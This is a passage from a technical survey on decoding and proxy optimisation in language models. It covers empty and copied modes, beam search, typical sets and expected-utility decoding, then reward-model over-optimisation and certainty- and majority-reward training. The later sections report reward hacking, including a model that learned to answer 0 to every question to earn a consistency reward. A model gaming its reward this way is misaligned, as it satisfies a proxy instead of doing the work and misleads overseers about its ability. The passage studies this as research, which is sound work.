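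Selection also explains how a tiny error in the probabilities can matter. An excessive probability of stopping immediately barely affects average calibration, but a search that compares all outputs will find it. Miscalibration and selection can therefore be parts of the same explanation, because selection magnifies the effect of miscalibration.

However, "error" here means any difference between the score and quality, even if the probabilities are correct. In the earlier example of 100 translators, the flat version's likelihood of 0.40 was a correct prediction of how often translators write it, but a poor measure of its quality.

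## The view that the most probable text is the wrong target

If 40 of 100 translators write the same flat translation and the other 60 each write a different, better one, a model with exactly the right probabilities ranks the flat version above each of the others. Some researchers conclude that the most probable output is the wrong target, however accurate the probabilities are. Aziz and Eikema (2025), in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, describe a language model as predicting what is possible, not what ought to be written. On this view, choosing an output from those predictions requires a separate rule.

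### The best choice under known probabilities

Statistical decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Let $u(y,h)$ be the value, from 0 to 1, of giving the reader output $h$ when a competent translator would have written $y$. Nobody knows in advance which $y$ the translator would have written, so the rule weights each possibility by its probability and adds up the results:

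$$\text{EU}(h) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(y,h)$$

The best choice is the $h$ with the largest total. Suppose an exact match is worth 1 and anything else 0. Every term in the sum is then zero except the one where $y = h$, so $\text{EU}(h) = P(h \mid x)$ and the best choice is the mode. Eikema and Aziz (2020) make this point about MAP decoding, another name for searching for the mode, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* They add that neither human judges nor automatic metrics grade translations by exact match.

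The mode also wins if every inexact match earns the same partial credit, because adding a constant does not change the order. Once some inexact matches are worth more than others, the mode can lose. Take three outputs A, B and C, where B is slightly more probable than A, and A and B each earn credit $s$ when the other is the correct one. Then

$$\text{EU}(A) - \text{EU}(B) = -\bigl[P(B) - P(A)\bigr](1-s) + P(C)\bigl[u(C,A) - u(C,B)\bigr]$$

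If A is a better substitute for C than B is, the second term is positive. When B's lead is small enough, the second term outweighs the first, so A is the best choice even though B is the mode.

The same thing can happen with the 100 translators. Suppose any two of the better versions score 0.8 against each other, while the flat version and a better one score 0.2. The flat version's expected utility is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52. A better version's is higher, at 0.01 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.56, even though the flat version is 40 times as probable.

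This result depends on the utility, which does not come from the model. If the better versions scored only 0.7 against one another, their expected utility would be 0.50 and the flat version would win. The rule also uses human text as the standard of quality. If 80 of the 100 translators wrote the flat version, it would win under either set of utilities, even though the other 20 translations were better.

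### Typical sets

An empty output can be the mode even when it is very rare. Suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.001 and gives the tokens of a good 20-token translation a geometric mean probability of 0.7. The translation's probability is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so the empty output is more probable. Sampling from this model would still produce an empty output only about once in 1,000 tries. The other samples could all be good translations, since about 1,250 translations with a probability of 0.0008 each would account for the remaining probability. If any two of these translations score at least 0.5 against each other, on a scale where an exact match scores 1, each has an expected utility of about 0.5 or more. The empty output has an expected utility of 0.001 if it scores 0 against everything except itself.

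Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis on language models, illustrates the general pattern with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every flip. But there is only one such sequence, and there are enormous numbers of mixed ones:

| Heads in 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of this many heads |
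|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. All heads is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads, but you will almost certainly never see it. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

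Information theory describes the outcomes that do occur with the idea of a typical set. The surprise of an outcome is $-\log_2 P(y)$, measured in bits, and the entropy $H$ is the average surprise. The typical set contains the outcomes whose surprise is close to that average:

$$S = \bigl\{\, y : \left| -\log_2 P(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon \,\bigr\}$$

For the coin, the entropy is 97.1 bits. With $\varepsilon$ set to 6 bits, the typical set is exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 73.7 bits, so it is far too probable to be in the set.

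Text seems to behave similarly. Welleck and colleagues describe research finding that mode-seeking decoding often produces outputs outside the model's typical set. They also report a hypothesis that greedy decoding and narrow beams work anyway because they happen to impose patterns of information characteristic of human text.

But an atypical output can still be good. If someone took a collection of excellent 100-word stories and misspelled each word with a probability of one in ten, a typical sample would have about ten errors, and the chance of a sample with none would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Each word would still be more likely to be spelled correctly than not, so the most probable text would have no errors and would be better than anything in the typical set.

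In another of Yoshida's examples, a model fills each of four slots in a sentence with either one common word (10% probability) or one of 90 rare words (1% each). The mode uses the four common words and has a probability of 1 in 10,000, while about 66% of samples use four rare words. The mode might suit a technical manual but be too bland for a novel. Typical sets explain why the mode can differ from ordinary outputs, but whether the mode is worse depends on what the reader wants.

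### How little probability the mode holds

Eikema and Aziz argue that researchers had been blaming translation models for faults that come from searching for the most probable output, the mode. The mode is one output among a vast number, so an empty mode does not show that a model puts most of its probability on short translations. To see how a model distributes its probability, they sampled from it.

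They trained Transformers to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions and without label smoothing. For every test sentence, they drew 1,000 samples and added up the likelihoods of the distinct translations among them. They also checked whether the beam search output was one of the samples.

| Test sentences | Probability covered by 1,000 samples | Sentences whose beam search output was sampled |
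|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training data, all directions | 16.4–57.8% | 54.3–92.2% |
| News, German and English | 6.9–9.1% | 44.3–49.3% |
| Separate test data, Nepali or Sinhala and English | 0.2–0.9% | 4.8–8.4% |

An output needs a probability of about 0.0007 to have an even chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, so many beam search outputs are rare under the model that produced them. For 46.7% of the English–German news sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Empty outputs were also rare. In the last two rows, they appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, depending on the translation direction, and those sentences had only about 1.2 empty outputs per 1,000 samples.

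Eikema and Aziz also compared samples, beam search outputs and human translations on the sentences held back from training. They looked at length, word frequencies, adjacent word pairs and pairs of words that appear in the same order. The samples matched the human translations fairly well on most of these measures. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and resembled the training text less. This is good evidence that beam search outputs are short at least partly because of the search for high likelihood, and not because the model generally tends to write short sentences.

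But a model can reproduce sentence lengths and word frequencies and still write poor translations. On the separate test data, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality, against 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz expected this, since drawing one sample is a way to study a model, not a way to choose a good translation. However, samples from a model that matched human translators perfectly would be as good as human translations, so a gap of this size suggests that the models give considerable probability to bad translations.

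A small probability also doesn't make the mode bad. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally excellent abstracts, and a model divides its probability evenly among them, each one is a mode with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Something else must explain why the most probable text is so often empty or otherwise useless.

### How rare errors become the mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, propose that the explanation is a small amount of bad text in the training data. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely. A share $e$ of the training examples have instead one of $K$ bad outputs, also equally likely. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives each good output a probability of $(1-e)/N$ and each bad one $e/K$. A bad output is the mode when

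$$\frac{e}{K} > \frac{1-e}{N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > \frac{K}{N+K}$$

For a simple sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the threshold is 10/30, so a third of the training data would have to be bad for the most probable output to be bad. For a paper with $2^{100}$ good abstracts and 10 bad ones, the threshold is 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable abstract would be bad, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad one only once in a trillion tries.

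A bad output can be more probable than any single good one because the good outputs' total probability is divided among so many texts. Longer texts generally allow more choices of wording, and each choice multiplies the number of good outputs. The most probable output would stay good only if the rate of bad outputs fell as fast as the number of good ones grew.

Real training data contains errors at rates far above these thresholds. Yoshida's thesis covers Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings used to train many translation systems. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, the German side has text and the English side is empty. The longest of these German texts is 884 characters long. With $K = 1$ and $e = 0.0039$, the empty output is the mode for any sentence with more than about 255 equally likely translations. A sentence has 256 translations if it allows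 eight independent choices between two wordings.

Yoshida and colleagues then searched for exact modes, using the method that Stahlberg and Byrne had applied to earlier translation models. They reduced its memory use so that it could handle LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers trained further to follow instructions and chat.

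| Model | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 2,002 news sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | 1,571 unfinished stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | the same 1,000 | 16% |
| Guanaco | the same 1,000 | 7.7% |

A much larger model still had the problem, though further training on full responses greatly reduced it. The empty outputs were improbable in every version, with a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco.

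The pattern across inputs fits the threshold. Most prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while the prompts for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally more open-ended. In translation, longer source sentences had empty modes more often. The probability of the empty output fell only moderately with length, but the probability of any one translation fell much faster.

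It is less clear whether bad training data caused the empty modes. The short stories were much cleaner than translation data, yet GPT-2 gave the empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues call this a model error and suspect that GPT-2's predictions of where texts end still partly reflected its earlier training. The further training data for Alpaca and Guanaco always contained a full response, so their empty modes do not reflect that data either. The translation model was trained with label smoothing, which other experiments have linked to empty modes. Yoshida's thesis suggests that the amount of smoothing was probably too small to change the mode, but did not test this.

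### What lies beneath the empty output

If bad outputs merely hide a good mode, removing the bad outputs should reveal it. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable text of a fixed length. The search gets slower as the length increases, so they stopped at 12 tokens. The table gives the results for a Chinese headline that a human translated as "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four".

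| Length in tokens | Likelihood per 100,000 | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 36.7 | (empty) |
| 4 | 9.9 | Four people died |
| 6 | 5.7 | Four people were killed. |
| 8 | 3.1 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 10 | 2.4 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. |
| 12 | 6.8 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The outputs become more informative as the length increases, and none is gibberish or a repetition loop. Yoshida and colleagues found the same for most other sentences, as long as the required length allowed a complete sentence. All 30 story endings in a random selection with a fixed length were grammatical and relevant.

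Fluent translations are not always accurate. For a Chinese sentence meaning "Leave your parents to me", the best 10-token output was "Leave it to me to trust my parents". Scores on BLEURT, a neural measure of translation quality, rose from 36.3 at 8 tokens to 47.9 at 12, compared with 27.7 for the unrestricted mode. The BLEU score at 12 tokens was only 5.8, partly because many of the human translations were longer.

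The 12-token limit also leaves out the cases where other faults are most likely. A repetition loop needs enough tokens to develop, and the repetitive GPT-2 texts that Holtzman and colleagues studied were up to 200 tokens long. Fixing the length does not exclude such loops or the other faults found in modes. LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's often copied part of it. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

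For longer translations, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate search. They trained a small network to predict how many tokens remained, and a beam search used its predictions to favour partial outputs that could finish naturally at the required length. They compared this with an ordinary beam search that had to stop at the same length. With a beam width of 5 and outputs as long as the human translation, the guided search found the more probable output 62.5% of the time. It scored 63.9 on BLEURT against 59.9 for the ordinary search, while BLEU barely differed (17.3 against 17.4). Part of this gain came from avoiding sentences that stopped halfway, but the result shows that more probable outputs can also be better ones when length is held fixed.

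Yoshida and colleagues therefore disagree with Eikema and Aziz about the remedy. They would still search for the most probable output, but only among outputs that are not empty, repetitive or otherwise broken. Length normalisation cannot exclude all broken outputs, because it does not penalise copies of the source sentence.

### Copied sentences in a well-calibrated model

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) had already found this problem with copies. Its main model, trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs, translated English to French well enough that professional translators preferred its output about as often as they preferred the human translation.

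Ott and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated for both tokens and sets of outputs. Their token-level test used the model's own samples, whereas token calibration as defined earlier requires correct preceding text. They found that all but very rare words appeared in samples about as often as in human translations. They also replaced certain words in the training data with one of two substitutes at a chosen rate, then retrained the model. Its samples reproduced the rate closely, but beam search greatly overused the more common substitute. A search for the most probable text tends to do this even when the model's probabilities are accurate, because the more common word is the more probable one at each choice.

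Ott and colleagues ran the same test as Liang and colleagues on sets of outputs, using the 200 translations that a wide beam found, and the total likelihood agreed well with the frequency. But the wide beam still gave worse translations. On 500 test sentences, BLEU fell from 41.6 at a beam width of 5 to 33.5 at 200. It also fell, from 81.5 to 65.8, when they scored the same outputs against ten human translations instead of one, so having a single reference does not explain the drop.

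They traced much of the fall to the training data. In 1.1% to 2.0% of their English–French and English–German training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. The model had learned to start copying about as rarely as copies appeared in the data, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue. A wide beam therefore keeps the improbable beginnings of copies that a narrow beam would drop. The share of copies among English–French outputs rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% at a beam width of 20.

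To test the cause, Ott and colleagues took English–German data without copies and replaced a random share of the translations with copies. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every beam width except 1 (greedy decoding). When they trained a model on the clean data alone, BLEU rose as the beam widened. For the model trained on the full data, filtering out poor training pairs and discarding copied outputs each greatly reduced the drop in BLEU at wider beams. This is stronger evidence of a cause than comparisons between different models, because the researchers changed the data and saw the effect change with it.

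Ott and colleagues point out that a perfect model's most probable output might also be a copy of the source sentence. If 1% of the training examples for a sentence are copies and the rest are split evenly among more than 99 translations, each translation is less probable than the copy.

Their own model, however, spread its probability over too many different outputs, which gave individual good translations too little. They used BLEU to measure how similar two random translations of the same sentence were. Two human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, and two samples from the model scored only 28.6. When good translations get too little probability, a copy can more easily be rated as more probable than they are, so inaccurate probabilities may have contributed to the fall even though the totals for sets of 200 looked right.

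### Calibration against clean text

A defender of the miscalibration view can reply that a model that matches contaminated training data is still miscalibrated with respect to the text people want. Competent translators do not copy 1% of source sentences or leave others blank. Ott and colleagues note that the standard hand-checked test sets contain no copies. A model that assigns copying a probability equal to its frequency in the training data is therefore overconfident about copying on those test sets.

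This reply is correct, and it limits what the threshold argument can prove. If the distribution contains no bad outputs, the mode must be a good one. Yoshida's thesis draws the same distinction between the training data and a clean distribution, and Yoshida accepts that a model trained only on clean data makes an error if it gives bad text any probability. With perfect probabilities for clean text, the mode can still be flat or unrepresentative, as with the 100 translators, but it cannot be an empty page.

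If the reply is right, fitting the training data more closely would not remove the curse, and neither would recalibrating on more data of the same kind, since the model's probabilities already match it. The model would need clean data, or some other information about which outputs are bad. Its probabilities would also have to be extremely precise. For the paper with $2^{100}$ good abstracts, a bad one must have a probability below about 10⁻³⁰, and no test based on counting outcomes could distinguish that from a probability of one in a trillion.

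Even a careful learner might give empty translations a small probability after training on data that contains none. Yoshida imagines developers who delete every empty translation from Europarl but leave the truncated ones, such as a German phrase meaning "And the lyrics continue" that is translated only as "And". Someone who had seen these examples would be unwise to risk $1,000 to win $1 on a bet that the test set had no empty translations. The small probability is a reasonable guess from limited evidence, even if it turns out to be wrong.

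In the position paper *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) argues more broadly that a useful model has to handle contexts it has never seen, and that this spreads its probability and produces bad modes. On this account, good modes are possible, but people should not expect them. Eikema also considers the existing explanations incomplete.

Maximising expected utility is much less sensitive to small errors of this kind. If bad outputs hold a share $e$ of the probability, the expected utility of any output $h$ is

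$$\text{EU}(h) = (1-e)\,\text{EU}_{\text{clean}}(h) + e\,\text{EU}_{\text{bad}}(h)$$

where the two terms on the right average over the good and the bad outputs separately. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the second term can change the gap between two outputs by at most $e$. The output that the rule chooses is therefore within $e/(1-e)$ of the best possible one on clean text. If 1% of the probability belongs to copies, the loss is at most about 0.01, however many good translations there are. The mode, by contrast, becomes a copy as soon as there are more than 99 equally likely translations.

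This guarantee is worthless if only an exact match counts. With more than 99 equally likely translations, each has an expected utility of about 0.01 or less, so the permitted loss allows even an output with no utility. The guarantee also assumes that a program can calculate expected utility over all possible outputs. Real systems can only estimate it from samples, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding.

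## How far the comparison with reward over-optimisation holds

Chatbot developers often optimise responses for the score of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Pushing this score too high makes responses worse, much as pushing likelihood too high makes translations worse. If the two declines have the same cause, a remedy for one might work for the other. But the causes can differ, because a perfect reward model would give its highest score to the best response, while a language model's most probable output can be poor even when its probabilities are perfect.

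### Measuring over-optimisation

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number $r$. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and assume that response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, while reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring responses more often.

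Measuring the decline with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised responses for the proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

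They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new distribution of responses $q$ with the original model's distribution $p$:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ concentrates on responses that were rare under $p$. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the average gold score followed the curve

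$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it declines later. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Quality falls slowly as $n$ increases because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If quality peaked at 100 samples, it would take about 5 million samples to lose the whole gain.

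Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, meaning less over-optimisation. Training on more comparisons also reduced over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fitted the reinforcement learning results better.

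Results for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, which is the correct answer. So the gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgement, and the experiment does not measure how far the two differ.

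### Later revisions of the curve

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

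where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $\rho$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, a larger divergence allows a larger gain. Beyond it the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and optimising harder only risks over-optimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

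Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Under either logarithmic form, much more data brings only a modest improvement. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

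Quality can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on human comparisons in one step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

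Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised thousands of randomly generated proxies in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The translation results varied in a similar way. With length-normalised scores, quality levelled off for German–English and fell for Russian–English.

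### Matching the parts

| | Reward over-optimisation | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Reward model's score | Likelihood |
| Strength of optimisation | Number of samples, $n$ | Beam width |
| True quality | Human or gold-model judgement | Human judgement or similarity to a reference |
| Source of candidates | A separate language model | The model that supplies the proxy |

In both decoding and reward over-optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked. The closest match in decoding is the likelihood trap, where human ratings of GPT-2 text rose with log-likelihood and then fell. In reward over-optimisation, plots of gold score against proxy score have a similar shape. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on these plots than on plots against KL divergence.

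To show that likelihood follows the same curve, researchers would need to draw $n$ outputs for each input, keep the most probable one and have people rate it. They would fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at small $n$, then check whether the fitted curve predicts the ratings at large $n$. The usual comparison of beam widths is a poor substitute because a beam width of 1 is greedy decoding, which already favours high-probability text, whereas a single random sample involves no optimisation.

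KL divergence doesn't work as a scale for beam search either. A search that always returns the same output $y$ has a $q(y)$ of 1, so its divergence from the model is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(y)$$

When a wider beam finds a more probable output, the divergence is therefore smaller. In the earlier example of translating "un chien", a width of 2 returned "A dog" (likelihood 0.202, divergence 1.60) and a width of 3 returned "One dog" (likelihood 0.227, divergence 1.48). In best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, the divergence grows as optimisation gets stronger.

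Decoding research has the advantage that exact search can find the most probable output, so Stahlberg and Byrne could measure the whole drop in quality. A reward model usually scores only complete responses, so a search can't rule out partial responses early, and even 60,000 samples give little information about the highest-scoring possible response.

### What changes when likelihood is the proxy

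In best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model, a bad response is selected only if the language model generates it and the reward model scores it too highly. These are separate networks, though they may share some errors. When likelihood is the score, an output that the language model gives too much probability is both sampled too often and scored too highly. If an empty translation is the mode and has a probability of 0.001, it appears in about 63% of batches of 1,000 samples and is selected every time it appears. Beam search is more vulnerable to these errors because it also uses likelihood to decide which partial outputs to keep.

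The likelihoods of all possible outputs must also add up to 1. A reward model can give a thousand excellent translations the same high score, but a language model can give them an average likelihood of at most 0.001. An output's likelihood, unlike its reward score, therefore depends on how many other good outputs exist.

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the divergence from the original model. This discourages responses that the original model would rarely write, on which a reward model is often least reliable. But always returning a single output $y$ gives a divergence of $-\log p(y)$, which is smallest when $y$ is the mode. If the mode is an empty output with a probability of 0.001, always returning it gives a divergence of 6.9, about the same as best-of-$n$ sampling with 2,700 samples. A limit on divergence that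 is loose enough to allow that sampling would therefore also allow a system that always returns the empty output.

Combining the penalty with likelihood as the reward shows what it does and doesn't prevent. Suppose we choose $q$ to maximise expected log-likelihood minus $b$ times the KL divergence from $p$. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) - b\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -b \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)^{1+1/b}}$$

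Let $Z$ be the sum of $p(y)^{1+1/b}$ over all outputs. Dividing by $Z$ turns these powers into a proper distribution, and the right-hand side becomes

$$-b\,\text{KL}\!\left(q \,\Big\|\, \frac{p^{\,1+1/b}}{Z}\right) + b\log Z$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is highest when the divergence is zero. The best $q$ is therefore $p^{1+1/b}/Z$.

With $b = 1$, this squares the probabilities and rescales them. With $b = 0.1$, it raises them to the eleventh power before rescaling, so an output with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.996 if the other two have 0.3 and 0.2. No value of $b$ changes the order of the outputs, so the penalty cannot move a good translation ahead of an empty one.

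A strong penalty can still keep a bad mode rare. In the earlier example, an empty output with a probability of 0.001 was the mode among about 1,250 good translations at 0.0008 each. Its share is only 0.13% with $b = 1$ and 0.9% with $b = 0.1$, but it reaches nearly 100% with $b = 0.01$. The penalty limits how far optimisation goes but doesn't change its direction. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs with reward models, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this could depend on their settings.

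### Training a model on its own certainty

The closest case to decoding is reinforcement learning that uses a model's confidence in its own output as the reward. This is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions. One rewards the likelihood of the whole output. Another rewards the average log-probability per token, a length-normalised score that some translation systems also use in beam search. Others reward low entropy, meaning that the next-token probabilities are concentrated on few tokens.

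The proxy changes during training, whereas in decoding it stays fixed. If a model optimises its current log-likelihood with a penalty for moving away from its current version, each round raises its current probabilities to the power $1 + 1/b$. With $b = 1$, five rounds raise the original probabilities to the 32nd power. Without a penalty, a model receives the maximum reward as soon as it gives any one output a probability of 1, whether or not that output was its original mode. Training could therefore settle on an output that no search of the original model would have found.

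In June 2026, Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested four certainty rewards on programming problems in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 problems and compared it with a control rewarded for passing test cases. The certainty rewards did well at first. The version that rewarded low token entropy solved 16.6% of the test problems at step 30, while the control reached 15.4% at step 100. All four then levelled off or declined, and the worst fell to 9.3% by step 200.

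| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Control, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the output | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

The control also wrote somewhat shorter responses, so part of the shortening may come from reinforcement learning in general. The rest looks like the beam search curse, with short, repetitive text to which the model assigns high probability. But the shortness must have a different cause, because all four rewards were averages per token, so a long response did not lose reward merely by having more tokens. Jin and colleagues suggest that short responses get higher certainty scores, perhaps because long reasoning contains more points at which the model is uncertain.

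Some runs failed in the opposite direction. By steps 150 to 170, responses under three of the four rewards were 8,000 tokens or longer, near the 8,192-token limit, and had almost no entropy. A long text can be as predictable as a short one if every token is nearly certain, as in a repetition loop. This fits the point that certainty rewards are highest for any output the model always produces.

Certainty also became a worse guide to correctness. After training on one of the rewards, the model was more confident in both its right and wrong solutions, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the control. Here optimisation made the proxy itself less reliable, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments the proxy stayed fixed while the responses moved to where it was unreliable.

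A small KL penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the reward that had declined most, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 and responses had shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. With two of the other rewards, the penalty slightly raised final accuracy and prevented the very long responses, but responses became short. Jin and colleagues stopped these runs at different steps, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The collapse also occurred in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, though less uniformly in the smaller one.

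### Rewarding the majority answer

Another version samples many solutions to a problem and rewards those whose final answer matches the most common one. Here too, as Aouad and colleagues note, the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/b}$.

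Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 35%. With $b = 1$ and a fresh vote each round, the wrong answer rises to 64%, 83%, 93%, 97% and 99% over five rounds. The right answer falls below 1%, even though it started almost level. Majority rewards therefore push a model towards its own mode, which here means its most common final answer. That answer need not come from the most probable text, because many different solutions can lead to the same answer.

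He, Zuo and colleagues analyse certainty and majority rewards mathematically and conclude that both sharpen the model's initial distribution. Sharpening helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it does not. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method they tested. The timing depended mainly on the model's initial knowledge, not on technical choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

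Sharpening doesn't explain the strangest failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science problems with majority rewards. By step 846 it answered 0 to two unrelated questions, after working out 68.4 grams for one and the correct formula for the other. Zero can hardly have been the most common answer to both at the start. The model had learned to give the same answer everywhere, which guarantees agreement, the only thing the reward measured. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned that answering 0 to every mathematics problem could earn this reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence both jumped just as its accuracy on unseen problems collapsed.

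Early in training, majority rewards can do better than the sharpening theory predicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared a model trained on majority answers with one trained on correct answers, and their training accuracy was indistinguishable for the first 15 steps. Of 66 hard mathematics problems for which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority by step 20 of majority training, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. If training on each problem only reinforced its existing majority, those 13 answers should not have changed. What the model learned on some problems apparently helped it with others, which cannot happen when a search picks outputs from a fixed model.

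### Does recalibrating a reward model help?

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each response. This kind of calibration differs from both token calibration and sequence likelihood calibration.

Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies because training on all-or-nothing labels had made the preference probabilities inaccurate. They rescaled the scores after the experiments, and note that this does not affect best-of-$n$ sampling, since multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which is highest. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty. Simple recalibration can therefore change how far optimisation goes, but it does not change the sequence of possible optima, including those past the peak.

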